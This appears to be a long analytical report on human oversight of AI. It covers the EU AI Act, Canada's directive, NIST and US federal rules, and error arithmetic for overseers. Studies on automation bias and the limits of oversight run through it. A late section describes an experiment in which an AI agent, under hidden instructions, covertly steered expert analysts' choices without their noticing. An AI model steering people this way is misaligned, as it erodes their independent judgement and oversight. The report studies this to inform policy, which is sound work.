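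Unlike ISO 14971, Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and it has no clause on benefit. A provider could argue that a large enough benefit makes a risk acceptable, and a regulator could reply that better results for most people don't excuse discrimination against a few. The article has no rule for deciding between them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace this kind of difficulty to the Act's mixture of two legal traditions. Product safety law measures harm against a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental rights law requires any interference to be proportionate and aims to give each person the greatest possible protection.

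The Act also sets no threshold for unacceptable inequality between groups. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise it for requiring providers to avoid discrimination without giving any measure of fairness. A provider can therefore choose its own measure, just as agencies can choose how much disparity to tolerate in De Fine Licht and Folland's procedure. The Act's clearest ethical limits are in Article 5, which bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring.

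Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not require a human to make or approve every decision, so an arrangement with a human on the loop can comply. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

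Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation then reports the results to the authority that supervises the market.

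*Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems* (De Santis and Esposito) offers a template for this assessment. The assessor ticks the rights affected, rates the severity and likelihood of harm, notes whether it is reversible, lists the safeguards and marks the remaining risk as acceptable, acceptable with conditions or unacceptable. The template has a field for the system's purpose but none for its expected benefit. It also goes further than the law in one respect, because Article 27 doesn't forbid an organisation to go ahead after an unfavourable assessment.

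### What applies before December 2027

None of these three duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies and procedures for checking compliance.

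The amendment could also reduce the requirements for medical AI after 2028. The European Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. Medical device law could meet that test for health and safety, but less easily for fundamental rights if manufacturers show compliance through ISO 14971, which defines harm narrowly.

In the meantime, the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models apply, as do medical device, discrimination and data protection laws. The amendment weakened one duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Of the parts of the Act already in force, this duty was the most relevant to human oversight in a hospital or court. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus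 on AI*, slightly overstates the case when it reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

Data protection law can restrict AI advice even when a person signs off on it. Laux and Ruschemeier cite an EU Court of Justice ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Under that ruling, a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even if an employee can decide otherwise. Once Article 14 applies, an organisation could therefore comply with it and still break the rules on automated decisions.

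### Canada's questionnaire

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the human role on four impact levels, from Level I, where effects are usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are often permanent. At Levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points at which humans intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The department head must approve a Level III system before it goes into use, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

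The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the changes. Under the official guidance of May 2026, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

That guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, explains how a department finds its level. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points (62 or more), the department takes 15% off its risk score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

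The questionnaire covers how the system would help clients, but no benefit reduces the risk score, so promising large benefits doesn't remove the need for a human decision. A department can remove that need by adding safeguards if its score is only a little above 50%. This may be reasonable when the safeguards are good, but many of them deal with things like privacy and record-keeping, which don't replace a person's judgement of a difficult case.

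Rights, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy all count as points in the score. The questions about a system's impact are worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about its data. A system with the maximum for impact and no other risk points would score 31% and fall in Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the decision. A real system would get points in other areas too, but the example shows that the level depends on the whole project, not just on how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

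Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower level by knowing less about its system. The *ff4ERA* scores share this fault. The directive also contains duties that don't depend on the trade-off, which makes it partly a limits-first framework. For example, whatever the system's level, departments must tell people how to challenge a decision.

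### Two American approaches

NIST published its framework in January 2023. De Santis and Esposito describe its four functions, which are Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. A hospital would map what the software is for, whom it could harm and what good it might do. It would then measure the risks, for instance by comparing missed cases between groups, and manage them by deciding whether to go ahead and which risks to deal with first. Govern covers the rules and responsibilities for the other three functions, including who oversees the system.

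The framework lists qualities that a trustworthy system should have, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, which NIST acknowledges can conflict. NIST doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable. It advises organisations to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, but leaves that judgement to them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The framework is voluntary, so even if NIST removes them, organisations can still measure whether a system's error rates differ between groups.

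M-25-21 has more force, but only within the federal government. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

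An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer may grant one if complying would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A system's usefulness can therefore be a reason to waive the safeguards. The definition of high-impact AI is also open to argument, because an agency can describe a score as just one factor among many. Testing that description would require finding out how often officials decide differently when they can't see the score.

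### Setting oversight by influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose to work out the form of oversight from two ratings. Influence is the weight of the AI's output compared with other evidence. Consequence is the harm a wrong decision could do, taking into account how severe and how probable it is and whether someone would notice the error in time. A matrix combines the two into a level of risk:

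| AI's influence | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

A human in command is meant for high risk, a human in the loop for medium and medium-high risk, and a human on the loop for low to medium risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić give three examples. They rate a bank's loan model as high in both influence and consequence, so a loan officer must control how the bank uses the model and make each final decision. A school's model for spotting students who may drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so teachers review its output before they act. Software for booking patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only need to watch for anomalies.

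Rating influence is a good idea because advice can't do much harm if nobody follows it and is close to automation if everyone does. Institutions can also measure influence. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm only slightly more often when its recommendation was visible, so its influence was small. A hospital could make the same comparison every year, since doctors may rely on software more as they get used to it.

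The link between the matrix and the forms of oversight is less convincing. Medium risk appears under both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. Three different situations count as medium, including a system that settles trivial matters by itself and a minor source of advice in a life-or-death decision. The matrix comes from a 2018 engineering standard for deciding how much evidence a computer model needs before anyone relies on it. Kandikatla and Radeljić added the forms of oversight and illustrated them with examples, but they didn't test whether the recommended form reduces errors.

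The scheme also doesn't account for how quickly a decision must be made. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest that a self-driving car should need human confirmation or human control for manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision, but a driver can't approve an emergency stop in the fraction of a second available. They recognise elsewhere that review can cause harmful delays in medical emergencies, yet neither of the scheme's ratings accounts for such delays. The scheme doesn't rate benefit either, so it recommends the same oversight whether the AI is slightly better than the human or far better.

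### An AI that ranks emergency calls

Suppose an ambulance service buys an AI system that listens to emergency calls and ranks the waiting callers by urgency. A dispatcher sees the ranking and sends the ambulances. In a year-long trial, ambulances reach patients with cardiac arrest sooner and 50 more survive. But the system often ranks people too low if they speak the local language poorly, and five of them die who would have lived under the old procedure.

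Under the EU AI Act the system is high-risk however accurate it is, because the Act's list includes AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help. The provider might claim an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance by arguing that the ranking only prepares the dispatcher's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because providers assess themselves and the criteria don't account for automation bias. A ranking that dispatchers rarely change does much more than prepare a decision. The argument should fail here anyway, because five people have died.

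From December 2027, the provider would have to reduce the misranking as far as technically feasible, perhaps by training the system on more accents, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 has no rule on whether the 50 survivors count in that judgement. A public ambulance service would also have to include callers who speak the language poorly among the groups at risk in its Article 27 assessment. Dispatchers would need the power to override the ranking, but the Act wouldn't require them to approve each caller's place in it.

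Canada's directive applies only to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so it wouldn't cover a city's ambulance service. A federal service that used the ranking might be covered, because the directive includes scores that are only shown to the officer who decides. Its lawyers would first have to settle whether sending an ambulance is an administrative decision, one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

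If it is, the verdict could depend on the points awarded for safeguards. Suppose the system gets 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the service then earns 62 points for safeguards, the system's risk score falls to about 81, or 48%. That moves it to Level II, where it may send ambulances without a dispatcher, although a mistake can still kill a caller. The 50 survivors don't affect either result.

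A service that follows the NIST framework would identify the callers at risk, compare waiting times by language, make its own decision and record its reasons. It could conclude that saving 50 people justifies the five deaths, or that no service should let one group be harmed to help everyone else.

| | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind a city ambulance service? | Yes, from December 2027 | No, only federal institutions | No, it is voluntary |
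| How risky is the system? | High, because of its purpose | Level II or III in this example | The service decides |
| Must a human decide each case? | No, but someone must be able to override it | At Level III, but not at Level II | The service decides |
| Do the 50 survivors count? | Unclear | Not towards the level | Yes, if the service wants them to |

Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix, the system would rate high on influence and consequence, so a dispatcher would have to make every final decision. With 30 callers waiting, checking each one could use up some of the time the ranking was meant to save.

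A better option than accepting or rejecting the system as it is may be to have dispatchers rank callers themselves whenever the software has trouble understanding the speech, and use its ranking for everyone else. This might still save most of the 50 additional survivors and prevent most of the five deaths. Under the EU rules, a provider that could build this into the system would have to do so before judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The NIST framework would encourage an ambulance service to look for such an option but would not require it to.

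### Awareness of automation bias without a test

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The duty is odd because a dispatcher can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong ranking when she is tired and the queue is long.

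Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but employers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Article 26, which covers the duties of employers and other users of AI, doesn't mention the bias. It only requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together and hold employers responsible for the causes they control.

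Proving a breach would be hard. A dispatcher who accepts one wrong ranking may have been biased towards the machine, or may have made a mistake she would have made anyway. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to examine many decisions and know which were right. The investigator could establish whether a patient had a cardiac arrest, but it is harder to establish whether a decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's standard of 80%, yet an overseer may still think the selection fair. An employer could then dispute whether the overseer was biased towards the machine.

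Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to ask whether overseers have been trained and warned about over-reliance, and whether the system has a stop button. This takes few resources, but every answer can be yes even if the overseers miss all the bad output. The other is an experiment that measures whether overseers detect and correct bad output.

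For the ambulance service, an experiment might use 200 recorded calls, 40 of which the AI has ranked wrongly. Suppose dispatchers rank 30 of those 40 correctly when working alone, but only 10 after seeing the AI's ranking. The 20 additional mistakes are a measure of automation bias. The test should also count how often dispatchers replace a correct AI ranking with a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a rule aimed only at over-reliance could encourage providers to make people too suspicious of the advice. On the other 160 calls, dispatchers might make 24 mistakes on their own and only 8 with the AI.

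These results would suggest weak oversight, because dispatchers missed three-quarters of the AI's errors. But the test contains far more of those errors than real work would. If the AI ranks only 2 calls in 100 wrongly in normal use, dispatchers would make about 6 mistakes per 100 calls with it and 15 without it. The service could therefore fail a test of oversight and still make better decisions with the AI than without. A regulator needs to know both how often dispatchers catch the AI's errors and how many mistakes they make with and without it.

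Experiments are expensive, their results may not carry over to another control room, and nobody knows how often a service should repeat them. In this one, the dispatchers corrected 25% of the AI's errors, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, so it couldn't show whether they had met a pass mark of 35%. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results.

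Routine records could show where an experiment is worth the money. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine decision time stamps for signs of inattention, such as a long series of rankings that a dispatcher approved within a second or two each. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendment, proposed that departments record each time a human overrides a system and use the findings to correct problems. A low override rate can mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking, but a regulator can use it to decide where to look.

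No one has yet set a pass mark for human oversight. In November 2026 the columnist McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, was still complaining that nobody explains how companies should carry out the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. Article 9 of the Act may help. It requires providers to test that a system meets all the requirements in its part of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, using metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. A regulator could argue that a provider must therefore test whether people can oversee its system effectively, against a target that the provider chooses but must fix before testing.

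Technical standards could set a common target. European and international bodies were drafting standards on oversight when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the postponement gives them more time. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the standards don't go out of date and companies have to keep up with the evidence. A small company may struggle to work out what the research requires of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as one solution.

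The content of the standards matters because a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. If the standard on oversight requires only training and an on-screen warning, a provider could be presumed compliant while dispatchers continue to accept three-quarters of its system's wrong rankings.

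## When human oversight lowers the risk

Human oversight is effective if a person's monitoring and intervention measurably reduce the likelihood or severity of harm compared with leaving the same system unchecked. If dispatchers can override an AI's ranking of emergency calls, their oversight is effective only if fewer callers come to harm than if the service had followed the ranking. Oversight can be ineffective even when the AI helps the dispatchers. People often decide better with AI than alone but worse than the AI would have by itself, and in those cases their overrides add more errors than they remove.

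### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a human overseer can reliably reduce risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

A human overseer has causal power if she can change what the system does or what follows from it. How much she needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while an admissions officer using software to assess applications might only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. An overseer doesn't gain causal power from a stop button that doesn't work or from raising objections that nobody acts on.

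Epistemic access means the human overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. She doesn't have to understand everything about the system. A dispatcher who can hear the call may realise that the AI has ranked a caller too low, even if she doesn't know how the AI processes speech.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can take away this ability, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

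The human overseer must also want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests. A racist with the power to override admissions software could reject Black applicants whom the software ranked highly. Well-meaning overseers can also fall short when their aims conflict. For example, a manager who has to keep hiring software fair and also recruit the candidates who look strongest may neglect fairness.

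The employer controls much of what helps or hinders an overseer. Time pressure limits what she can find out, and in extreme cases she can't intervene before the system acts. She may pay more attention if she knows she will have to explain her decisions, but she may stop overriding the system if she has to file a report each time.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for what she does or fails to do. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The doctor who has a few seconds to approve each head scan can't learn enough to oversee the software, and for the same reason she isn't responsible for the errors she lets through. A hospital would therefore be wrong to present her as its safeguard or to blame her for a missed bleed. Sterz and colleagues warn, however, against treating their account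 of responsibility as a blueprint for the law.

The conditions are deliberately vague, because a factory and a court need different kinds of oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. For decisions that have a right answer, simple arithmetic can largely determine how much is needed.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and is wrong at a rate *e*. A doctor checks its answers. She corrects a share *c* of its errors, but she also wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct outputs. The error rate after her check is:

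*final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o*

The term *e*(1 − *c*) counts the errors she lets through, and (1 − *e*)*o* counts the ones she adds. Without her, the error rate would be *e*. She therefore lowers it only if she corrects more errors than she adds, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. Rearranged, this is:

*c/o > (1 − e)/e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 9 if the software is wrong 10% of the time, and 99 if it is wrong 1%. The more accurate the software, the better the doctor has to be at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, because more of the outputs she might override are correct.

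Take a doctor who corrects 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs, which gives a ratio of 20. This is what she does to 10,000 decisions by systems of different quality:

| AI's error rate | c/o must exceed | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 210 | 1,410 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 670 |
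| 5% | 19 | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 60 | 297 | 337 |

She halves the errors of the worst system and more than triples those of the best one, although she is equally careful with both.

If she overrode the software at random, *c* and *o* would be equal, and she would help only if the software was wrong more than half the time. If she ignored it and used her own judgement, she would help only if she was more accurate than the software. To improve on software that is more accurate than she is, she has to override it mainly when it is wrong, which takes evidence it didn't use or some visible sign of its mistakes. Her epistemic access is enough for a decision of this kind if it raises *c/o* above the break-even figure.

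The imagined ambulance service fails this test. Its dispatchers corrected 25% of the AI's wrong rankings and wrongly changed 5% of its correct ones, a ratio of 5. If the AI misranks only 2 calls in 100, the ratio would have to exceed 49 for oversight to reduce mistakes. With the AI, the dispatchers make about 6 mistakes per 100 calls, which is fewer than they make without it, but the AI alone would make only 2. If all mistakes are equally bad, the service benefits from the AI but loses part of that benefit through its oversight.

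The formula is simplest for yes-or-no decisions because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can correctly reject the software's suggestion and then pick another wrong one, so *c* should include only the errors that she replaces with the right answer. Both *c* and *o* also need to be measured again after an upgrade, since people tend to check a reliable system less. If the doctor stops checking altogether, both figures fall to zero and she no longer affects the number of errors, but the hospital still pays for her time.

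### When some errors are worse than others

Overseers can add more errors than they correct and still reduce harm, if the errors they correct are worse. If each corrected error would have done *H* times as much harm as each added one, the requirement becomes:

*c/o > (1 − e)/(e × H)*

In the last row of the table, the doctor corrects 60 errors and adds 297. She still reduces harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least five times as bad as the ones she adds.

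For software that detects brain bleeds, the effect of overriding it depends heavily on whether it flagged or cleared the scan. Overriding a correct flag means missing a bleed, while overriding a false one only spares the patient a false alarm. If the software cleared the scan, a mistaken override only causes a false alarm, but a correct one catches a bleed. The next table applies the formula separately to the flagged and cleared scans in Tombach and colleagues' German data. Its last column assumes that a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio at which the two thresholds of the older Indian system came out equal.

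| Scans the radiologist checks | AI right | AI wrong | c/o must exceed if all errors are equal | c/o must exceed if a miss is 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 294 | 101 | 2.9 | 55 |
| Cleared | 2,545 | 20 | 127 | 6.7 |

A radiologist can help much more easily by checking the flagged scans if all errors count the same, but checking the cleared scans becomes the easier way to help once misses count for more. Some hospitals might still have radiologists check every flagged scan and none of the cleared ones, which may be sensible in practice because there are only 395 flagged scans and 2,565 cleared ones. However, wrongly overriding the software is most dangerous on flagged scans, so a radiologist at such a hospital should need strong evidence before she dismisses a flag.

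### Judges and hotline workers

In practice, overseers differ widely in how well they choose when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. Because cases reached the judges more or less at random, the researchers could use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

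"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides of a fairly accurate algorithm introduce many more errors than they correct. If the algorithm is wrong about one defendant in five, 100 random overrides will fix about 20 wrong recommendations and make about 80 right ones wrong.

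The remaining 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this was because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. The judge in the Dane County trial may have been similar. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that this judge made fewer errors than the algorithm would have, though their estimate covers all decisions, not only overrides. A court system that gives every judge the same freedom to override gets the average result, which in Angelova and colleagues' data was worse than following the algorithm.

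De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers saw a risk score for each reported family. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

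So these workers were selective, as the formula requires. They softened the effects of a broken score, though this doesn't establish that they were selective enough to beat a working one. The kind of error probably helped them, because a person who has heard the call and can look up the family's history has a chance of noticing when software works from faulty data. By contrast, a bail algorithm makes many of its errors because people are unpredictable, and a judge can't see in advance which low-risk defendant will commit a crime. Oversight is therefore more promising as protection against malfunctions than against the ordinary errors of a system that works properly.

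### Doctors with a failing AI

People can miss an AI malfunction even when it happens in front of them. In an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They were 11 experienced doctors, 19 doctors in specialist training and 18 final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

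The AI's accuracy then fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another hint to participants that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Psychologists call this second approach cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before the AI can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants catch the AI's errors.

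With the AI's help, participants judged 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the advice didn't improve performance overall, and in the last block the group that did so scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. When the researchers asked participants what they had noticed, only six people (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Even when asked directly whether the system had changed, only 37.5% reported a decline.

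In the last block every piece of advice was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that participants corrected 58% of the AI's errors. Tossing a coin would have corrected half, about as many as the group that judged first. In the first block, the 48 participants made about 89 mistakes in 480 answers, while the AI made 48. By the error formula, participants overrode between about 41 (9%) of the AI's 432 correct answers, if they caught none of its errors, and about 89 (21%), if they caught all of them. They were already overriding too much good advice when the best policy was to accept all the AI's advice.

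Lack of medical knowledge can't explain the decline. The participants who judged first answered before each piece of advice, and those answers didn't become significantly less accurate from block to block. Their confidence in their answers did fall, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants, after hearing that the AI was 96% accurate, began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

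That was a fairly sensible reaction, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is then eight times as likely as the doctor to be right. She would need many disagreements, or feedback about the correct answers, before she had good reason to reject the 96% figure. If she judges first, she has an opinion of her own, but she still doesn't know whether to believe it or the AI's. In the last block, judging first may have made things worse, because the AI contradicted every correct answer a doctor gave.

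Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight. The first is that the human with AI does better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do at least as well as the human alone. Participants failed the first criterion while the AI was reliable. After the AI deteriorated, they met the first but failed the second, because they did worse than they would have done without advice.

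| | AI 90% reliable | AI 60%, 50% and 0% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| At least as good as the human alone? | Not found to fail | No |

A hospital that adopts only one of these criteria could draw the wrong conclusion. If the AI is always wrong, a doctor who is right 58% of the time with its advice does much better than the AI alone, but her patients would be better off if she worked without it. Comparing her aided accuracy with the AI's shows whether she reduces the risk of a system the hospital is going to use anyway. To judge whether it should use the system, the hospital needs to know how accurate she is without it.

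The experiment was small and artificial. Real AI systems rarely fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about a patient than one heart sound. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret, since nobody can separate their effect from that of the bad advice. In some ways, though, a failing system is harder to notice in a hospital, where doctors are tired and have other things to do. A slow decline over several months would also give them fewer contradictions to notice on any one day.

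### Training and flawed advice

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

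Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the flawed advice affected scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The AI's advice was also wrong far more often than a good model's would be, and a doctor who expects one answer in a hundred to be wrong will read it differently than if she knew half were wrong. Still, the trial is evidence against treating a training course as proof of effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues list training among the measures that could support all four of their conditions, and specifically mention practice on a system's actual errors.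 A general course on AI gives a doctor less help in recognising a wrong diagnosis that is fluent and plausible.

### Advice with no wrong answer

In the studies so far, the AI's advice was either right or wrong. Many critical decisions also involve choices on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as which outcomes to measure or how much evidence to demand. These are the choices people most often expect a human to make. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic tested this assumption on its own AI model, Claude.

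In the trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 analysts trained in causal inference (methods for working out what causes what) used Claude to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. A fictional farming cooperative was deciding whether to expand the programme or end it, and its board would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, describes two of them: whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. Each choice could move the estimated effect by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold.

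A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying any data, and to abandon that option if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. In 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view first, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

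Few analysts acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had been assigned a position.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the researchers also assigned the agent a preference between expanding and ending the programme, the share of analysts who recommended the assigned option rose by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent had already influenced the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An organisation that reserves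 the final decision for a human but ignores the intermediate choices may therefore leave much of the result to the AI.

The error formula doesn't apply to these choices, because neither option was an error. A reviewer checking the finished analysis for mistakes would have found nothing wrong with either option. Of the four conditions, the analysts met the one for causal power, since they could have told the agent to use the other option at any time. But they often didn't know there was a decision to make and had no reason to make it differently. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

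IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, only 11 analysts worked without AI, so the percentages correspond to about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50. 新智元 reports that these 11 had chosen to work without it. The difference is large, but some of it could be due to differences between the people who chose to use AI and those who didn't. If most of it is due to the AI, the agent that made the analysts' judgement less independent also made their analyses more competent, and an organisation that took it away to protect their independence could get worse advice.

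The trial has other limitations. The researchers told the agent to take sides, which agents normally aren't told to do. The trial used only one task, with made-up data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and an expert working on a familiar subject would probably start with more opinions of her own. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, according to KIberblick. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

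But an agent can favour some options even without hidden instructions. When the researchers assigned the agent no side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 20 public agencies use the same model to evaluate similar programmes, their analysts may all make the same choices. A minister could easily mistake this for agreement among 20 independent experts. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe, on a larger scale.

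### Loss of skill

An overseer who meets every condition today may not meet them in five years, because people get worse at tasks they no longer practise. If a doctor loses the ability to read scans without help, she will catch fewer of the software's errors and be less able to take over when it breaks down.

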